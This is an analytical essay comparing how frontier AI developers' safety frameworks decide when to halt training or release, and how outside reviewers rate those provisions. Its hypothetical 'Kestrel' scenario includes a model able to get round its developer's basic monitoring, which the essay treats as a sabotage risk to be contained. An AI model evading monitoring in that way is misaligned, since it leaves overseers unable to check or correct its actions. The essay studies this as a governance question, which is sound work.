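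A restricted release protects the public only if outsiders can't gain access to the model. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. The protection is also weaker if the public version of a model has the same weights as the restricted one, because only safeguards then keep users from its dangerous abilities.

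### Anthropic's hold on general release

Amodei disclosed a broader hold on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson describes the hold as a six-week delay, but in Amodei's essay the six weeks are the delay to pretraining, and the hold on release has no end date.

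Anthropic's hold on general release covers new frontier models and has delayed some launches. Customers can still use models already released, and the word "general" seems to leave room for a limited release to selected customers. The hold ends when the classifiers are good enough, which is a better exit condition than a date because it depends on the missing safeguard. However, Amodei gave no figure for how well the classifiers must perform, so Anthropic can decide for itself when they are good enough.

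It is also unclear when the hold began. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months, and Tech Trenches dates the latest versions of both to 9 November. The hold may have started after these releases or covered only more capable models, so they don't show that Anthropic broke it. Outsiders can't tell which launches Anthropic postponed or for how long.

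Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy may have required the hold, but Amodei's explanation does not establish whether it did. In that version, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better. Releasing a stronger model would have broken that promise if the classifiers could not protect it to that level, but the hold was voluntary if Anthropic was aiming for a higher standard.

Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This goes further than version 3.4 of its safety framework, which has no rule restricting internal use because of misalignment alone. Amodei did not name the model or say which uses the company had postponed.

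Holding back a release, though short of a full halt, can still lose a developer part of its lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months earlier in 2026. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei estimated that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold lasted more than twice as long as the planned six-week delay to pretraining.

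### The 14-day wait

Under Amodei's third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that work on safety, security and alignment is exempt and can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Capabilities research can also continue with older models. The restriction ends after 14 days, whether or not Anthropic has finished a safeguard or reached any finding about the model, so it only slows research down. If testers found something worrying on the tenth day, Anthropic would have to make a separate decision to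 keep the model out of capabilities research after the fourteenth.

Each 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by much less than 14 days, because its researchers still have the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 30% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they would do about 10.8 days' worth of work with the new one (14 ÷ 1.3), so they would lose a little over three days. The losses add up if Anthropic waits with every new model, and researchers lose more time per wait if each model is a larger improvement on the last.

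Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates are not independent, since both come from models by the AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

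Lifland more usefully draws a comparison with the six-week delay to pretraining, which he estimates would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime. If he is roughly right, a modest restriction that Anthropic applies to every new model would slow progress more than a single, widely reported delay. The comparison leaves out the security work Anthropic is doing during the six weeks, which is the purpose of the delay.

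Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants in legislation would delay the automation of research by about two months. He supports the wait but thinks it should be longer, and he values Anthropic's trial partly as practice.

The exemption will be difficult to police. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also produces a more capable model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as alignment work, and that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a record of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator could do both. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, although Zvi Mowshowitz complains that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access that phrase implies.

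### Whether partial measures make stopping less likely

A clear advantage of partial measures is that a company can match them to the danger. The model in the two-month case is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon. Blocking answers that give such help and protecting the weights address that danger directly, whereas taking the model away from several hundred programmers mostly stops them from using it to write code.

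A company is also more likely to use a measure that does less harm to its business. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in such cases "we want to bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*). If the only cautious response had been to cancel the launch, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to conclude that the model was safe. Kaplan also said that "we really don't want to impact customers".

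The same flexibility lets a company comply with its framework without stopping. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could have launched a dangerous model with unfinished safeguards if two executives decided that substitute measures were just as good. The public would have been no less safe if they were right, but the executives also had a business to run, and as TIME pointed out, no regulator checked whether the company was following its policy.

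Anthropic's measures of November 2026 are even more flexible, because the company can end nearly all of them when it chooses. Mowshowitz wrote of version 3 that Anthropic's leaders will now "decide what they think is right and then do it". Their decisions that autumn were mostly cautious, and Anthropic gave up enough for them to count as evidence that it will hold a model back even when no rule clearly requires it. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

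The first reading is right about the measures themselves, since a narrow restriction often does as much good as a halt and a company is more likely to impose it. The second correctly identifies a fault in how companies have written them. Version 2.2 nearly corrected this fault by requiring withdrawal or deletion if interim measures failed, but it set no deadline for replacing those measures with the full standard and required no outside test of whether they worked. With a deadline and an outside test, Anthropic could still have launched with interim measures but could not have relied on them indefinitely.

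## The provisions compared

The current frameworks differ widely in what they stop, but nearly all leave the decision to stop to the company's own executives. The table covers the main frameworks in force, with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy for contrast.

| Framework | What triggers it? | What does it stop? | Who decides? | When may work resume? | How firm? | What exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
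| Anthropic v2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | ASL-3 safeguards needed, or need not ruled out, and not ready | Release; pretraining if security is missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 standard met | "Will" | Interim measures; footnote on rivals |
| Anthropic v3.4 (July 2026) | Model can automate AI research, and Anthropic clearly leads or all close rivals are careful | Development and deployment, "as needed" | The same two; board and Trust approve some reports | Risk contained, lead lost or rivals matched | A promise in two scenarios only | Rivals' conduct is part of the trigger |
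| OpenAI v2 (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | High: release. Critical: development too | Chief executive; board may reverse | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | "Must" | Clause on rivals |
| Google DeepMind v3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked or Critical Capability Level | Release and high-risk internal use; training only by implication | Unnamed governance body | Body accepts the remaining risk | Firm on release, silent on stopping training | Low-risk releases; rivals' weak safeguards |
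| Meta v2 (April 2026) | High or critical risk | High: deployment. Critical: development too | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | Safeguards bring risk down to moderate | "Will only continue" if conditions are met | A safer release plan can lower the rating |
| Microsoft | A risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Development and deployment | Designated senior executives | Mitigation practices catch up | "Will" | None in the clause |
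| Amazon | Danger threshold met despite safeguards | Release | Senior leadership receives the test results | Additional safeguards in place | "Will not deploy" | Other companies' models |
| xAI (August 2025) | Failed benchmark, or a serious risk in use | Release, or a running system | Unclear | Benchmark met | Mostly "may" | None needed |

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on passages quoted or summarised by METR and by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The companies may have revised their frameworks since then.

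The columns need to be read together. Microsoft's commitment uses the firm word "will", for example, but covers only risks that the company cannot mitigate. xAI has a numerical test for release, but if a system already in use turns out to be dangerous, it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

Anthropic's current policy is the only one in the table that ever requires the consent of a body outside the company. That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and its consent is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument. Among the smaller signatories, Naver places the final decision furthest from management, with its board or a risk management committee.

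### An invented model, half trained

Kestrel is a hypothetical model six weeks into a twelve-week training run. Three weeks of pretraining remain, followed by three weeks of reinforcement learning, and the launch is scheduled for the day training ends. A few researchers already use an early copy to write training code for the next model. A test then shows that Kestrel has crossed a danger threshold, and the safeguard it needs won't be ready for eight weeks.

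If a framework blocks only the release, the launch slips two weeks, from week 6, when training ends, to week 8, when the safeguard arrives. If it stops training, the launch slips eight weeks, to week 14, because the remaining six weeks of training can't restart until week 8.

The danger could take three forms:

- **Biological misuse:** Kestrel can guide a novice through making a known weapon. Its weights are secure, but the filters are not ready.
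- **Weight theft:** Kestrel has the same ability and the filters are ready, but the security is not.
- **Sabotage:** Kestrel can get round the developer's basic monitoring, and nobody can tell whether it would. Its weights are secure, but better monitoring is not ready.

| Framework | Biological misuse | Weight theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v2.2 | Launch, 2 weeks, unless interim measures suffice | Pretraining, 8 weeks | Internal use, 8 weeks, if Kestrel can do an entry-level researcher's job; no clear answer on training |
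| Anthropic v3.4 | Launch, 2 weeks | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |
| OpenAI v2, at High | Launch, 2 weeks | Probably launch, 2 weeks; no answer on training | Large-scale internal use, 8 weeks, if High for cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind v3.1 | Launch, up to 2 weeks | Training, up to 8 weeks, by implication | High-risk internal use and launch, until approved |
| Meta v2 | Launch, 2 weeks | Development, 8 weeks, if rated critical | Internal use, if rated high; development too, if critical |
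| Microsoft | Launch, 2 weeks; no clear answer on training | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Amazon | Launch, 2 weeks | Launch, 2 weeks | Launch, 2 weeks, if Kestrel can automate AI research |
| xAI | Launch, up to 2 weeks | No rule | Launch, if Kestrel fails an honesty test |

In the biology case, all the frameworks hold the launch for about two weeks, and none clearly stops training. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could avoid the delay by approving a temporary block on all biology answers. At Google DeepMind, the governance body could avoid it by deciding that Kestrel adds little risk because a rival's model has equally weak filters. At OpenAI, the chief executive would decide. If Kestrel could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, it would count as Critical there, and training would have to stop as well.

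The frameworks lead to different results in the theft case. Only version 2.2 definitely requires a pause, but if the testers had found the danger four weeks later, Kestrel would have been in its RL stage, which the pause did not clearly cover. Meta's chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk could stop development by rating the model critical, on the ground that a thief could use it in an attack. Google DeepMind's governance body could also stop development, or it could find the existing security adequate and let development continue.

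If the model were at the High capability level, the developer would be in breach of OpenAI's framework for all eight weeks, but no clause requires it to stop training. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, the developer would report that its security had weakened and try to restore it while the training run continued. xAI writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", as Stelling and colleagues note, so its framework contains no specific requirement that a developer could apply.

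In the sabotage case the launch date hardly matters, because researchers are already using the early copy to work on the next model's training code. Google DeepMind's rule addresses that use directly, and the researchers would need the governance body's approval to continue. Meta's rule would also cover it if Meta rated the model high, because Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment. The outcome at OpenAI depends on whether Kestrel is also good at hacking. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, the researchers could keep using the copy.

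All of this assumes that the developer tested Kestrel at the halfway point. Microsoft runs its first tests during pretraining, and Amazon also tests during training. Under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules, the first full test might not come until just before release. A developer that waited until week 6 to test would find the danger after training had finished, too late to halt it. If it began work on the safeguard then, the launch would still slip by eight weeks.

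### METR's two counts

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the best starting point for comparing halt provisions because it treats halting deployment and halting development as separate commitments. In the December 2025 edition, METR recorded which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained but did not grade them.

Nine companies have conditions for deployment and eight have conditions for development. Six have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for development, and Cohere has neither.

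By METR's count, the same six companies also define capability thresholds, try to draw out a model's full ability in tests, and state when they test. A halt provision depends on all three. METR finds no capability threshold for Nvidia, so it is unclear what would trigger its halt provision.

METR's result is easy to check against the quotations, but its method tests only whether a provision is present, which is an easy standard to meet. Microsoft's "we will pause" and Nvidia's "mechanisms to pause" both count as a yes. METR also quotes the same Google DeepMind passage under both headings.

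### Scores for the promise to stop

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion receives one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and a commitment worded "we may consider" should score lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

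The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. One criterion is whether a company has a policy to put development on hold until it has sufficient controls. No company scored above 50% on it.

| Company | METR: halts deployment? | METR: halts development? | Stelling and colleagues: policy to hold development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 50% |
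| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 50% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 25% |
| Magic | No | Yes | 25% |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues explain why each of the leaders received only half marks. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical threshold but does not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic's commitments in version 2.2 were worded less firmly for deployment than for training. Meta's old threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, and xAI's commitment was "heavily hedged".

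The xAI score is too generous. xAI says it "may" shut down a running system, which is not a promise to stop developing one. Under the study's rule about discretionary language, xAI should rank below Microsoft, which "will pause development and deployment". Neither xAI's shutdown clause nor Microsoft's pause clause is tied to a particular threshold, so if Microsoft lost marks for that, xAI should have too.

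Halt policies have very little effect on the overall scores. The hold criterion makes up 20% of a subsection, which makes up 65% of one of four equal parts, so it accounts for 3.25% of the total (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). A company with no halt policy could write a perfect one and gain only about three points out of 100. Anthropic's 34% is therefore weak evidence that it will stop, since the score mostly reflects its evaluation methods, governance and security.

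The twelve companies scored much better on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead than on stating what the decision must be. Ten scored 50% or more for their decision procedures, and six scored 75%.

SaferAI's earlier ratings, from October 2024, are not directly comparable because they were also based on system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third overall. There is no obvious favouritism in G42's score for halting, which was 25%.

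### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

The index gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. It does not grade halt provisions separately, but it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the finding for all four companies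 together.

The finding is right about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute recommends that both reverse the change. It is partly right about OpenAI, which still requires a halt at the Critical level but has narrowed the list of dangers that trigger it and added a clause about rival developers.

It is doubtful that Meta's April 2026 rewrite weakened its halt provision. The rewrite dropped the words "we will stop development" but widened the trigger and tightened the exit condition. The institute's own summary of Meta's thresholds includes the wider trigger. A reviewer who noticed the deletion but missed the new definition of the trigger would have wrongly concluded that the provision was weaker.

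Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index. He said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't support so broad a charge. In the biology case, all of them would still delay Kestrel's launch, although the allowances for rivals could let some companies release it sooner. Russell may have been judging the companies' plans and conduct as well as their frameworks.

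The reviewers' concern about who can stop a release is easier to support. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

The index also records that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they supported the option of a slowdown or pause, but none had offered to go first. The proposals required several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms each could verify. Anthropic later delayed pretraining by six weeks, which was a modest exception.

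### Whether reviewers agree about the same text

METR and Stelling et al. read the same editions of the main frameworks, so their results can be compared. If a score of 25% or more counts as a condition for halting development, they agree on nine of the twelve companies. If each had assigned the same number of yeses at random, they would have agreed on seven on average. Their agreement is therefore not much better than chance, though twelve companies are too few to conclude much from the difference.

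The two reviews disagree about xAI, Amazon and Google DeepMind. For xAI and Amazon, this is probably because the reviews measure slightly different things. Stelling and colleagues consider the withdrawal of deployed models under the same criterion, so a promise about release or a running system may earn some credit. METR counts such promises in its deployment column, which is better because a developer that promises not to release a model can still train it.

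METR and Stelling and colleagues interpret Google DeepMind's framework differently. METR takes its statement of when development is acceptable to imply that development would halt otherwise. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10%, the score for a topic "barely acknowledged". The low score is closer to the framework's text.

Stelling and colleagues list five changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 that lowered the company's scores, but not the deletion of its sentence about putting development on hold. The old wording, "may involve", may have earned too little credit for its removal to lower the scores.

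xAI's framework of August 2025 offers the cleanest test, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded the same text that the other two had read:

- METR found a condition for halting deployment and none for halting development.
- Stelling and colleagues gave it a joint top score for its policy on holding development.
- The Future of Life Institute concluded that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

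METR and the institute can both be right, because xAI publishes a criterion for release but does not specify who checks the result or what they must do if a system fails. The 50% that Stelling and colleagues gave xAI for halting does not fit with these assessments or with the 10% they gave it for decision procedures.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether the seven reviewers agreed. An average of C could mean that all seven gave a C or that they were split between A and F. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a better design in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, with seven criteria and 21 indicators that could be applied through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and then grade again. Comparing the two rounds would show how much they disagree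 and whether the disagreement lasts. But the paper includes only sample grades to illustrate the method, and Stelling and colleagues report that the rubric had not yet produced an assessment of real frameworks.

Some of the results are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have replaced the texts that METR and Stelling and colleagues read. The 50% for Anthropic applies to a promise that no longer exists, and the 50% for Meta rests partly on a "uniquely enable" test that Meta has since supplemented with a broader one. OpenAI's and xAI's texts were still current at the institute's evidence cutoff in June 2026. The institute read version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, two revisions before the present one, but the wording of the promises to delay has not changed, so its criticism still applies.

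### What the texts reveal about conduct

Outsiders can use a published framework to check what a company promised, when it changed the promise, and whether a known action broke it. The frameworks also help them distinguish required delays from voluntary ones, which would otherwise look alike. OpenAI's framework required it to hold Astra back, whereas Anthropic appears to have delayed its next pretraining run by choice.

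The provisions are a poor guide to what a company will do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic held up training in 2026, although a reader who knew only their frameworks would have expected OpenAI to stop some of its training and Anthropic to carry on. OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training also went beyond anything its framework required. Two companies in one unusual year can't settle how much the wording matters, but they show that a company with weak provisions can still make a cautious decision.

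A developer with a more strongly worded framework can also break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They add that Grok 4 exceeded cyber capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the following month, omitted them.

The same revision replaced several uses of "would" with "may". xAI had committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and now says it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues are cautious about interpreting such changes, since a company can simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules. They ask companies to publish their reasons, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, so that outsiders can judge whether a change reflects what the company has learned or a weaker commitment.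 Published reasons help, but a company can also give good reasons for a change that serves its own interests.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own practices than at helping others hold those companies to account. This is a serious limitation for a halt provision. Loose wording may be sensible while a company is still learning how to test for a danger, but the provision matters most when stopping is expensive, and the company then needs a rule it cannot easily reinterpret.

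To learn how a provision works in practice, an outsider would need dated records of test results, the decisions that followed, and any work that stopped. The Future of Life Institute had no such records. It relied on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and had to assume official reports were true.

Audits could fill part of the gap. G42 commits to an annual external audit of its compliance, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review about once a year. Anthropic limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could have checked that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the right documents before training continued, without having to assess whether the model was safe enough to train.
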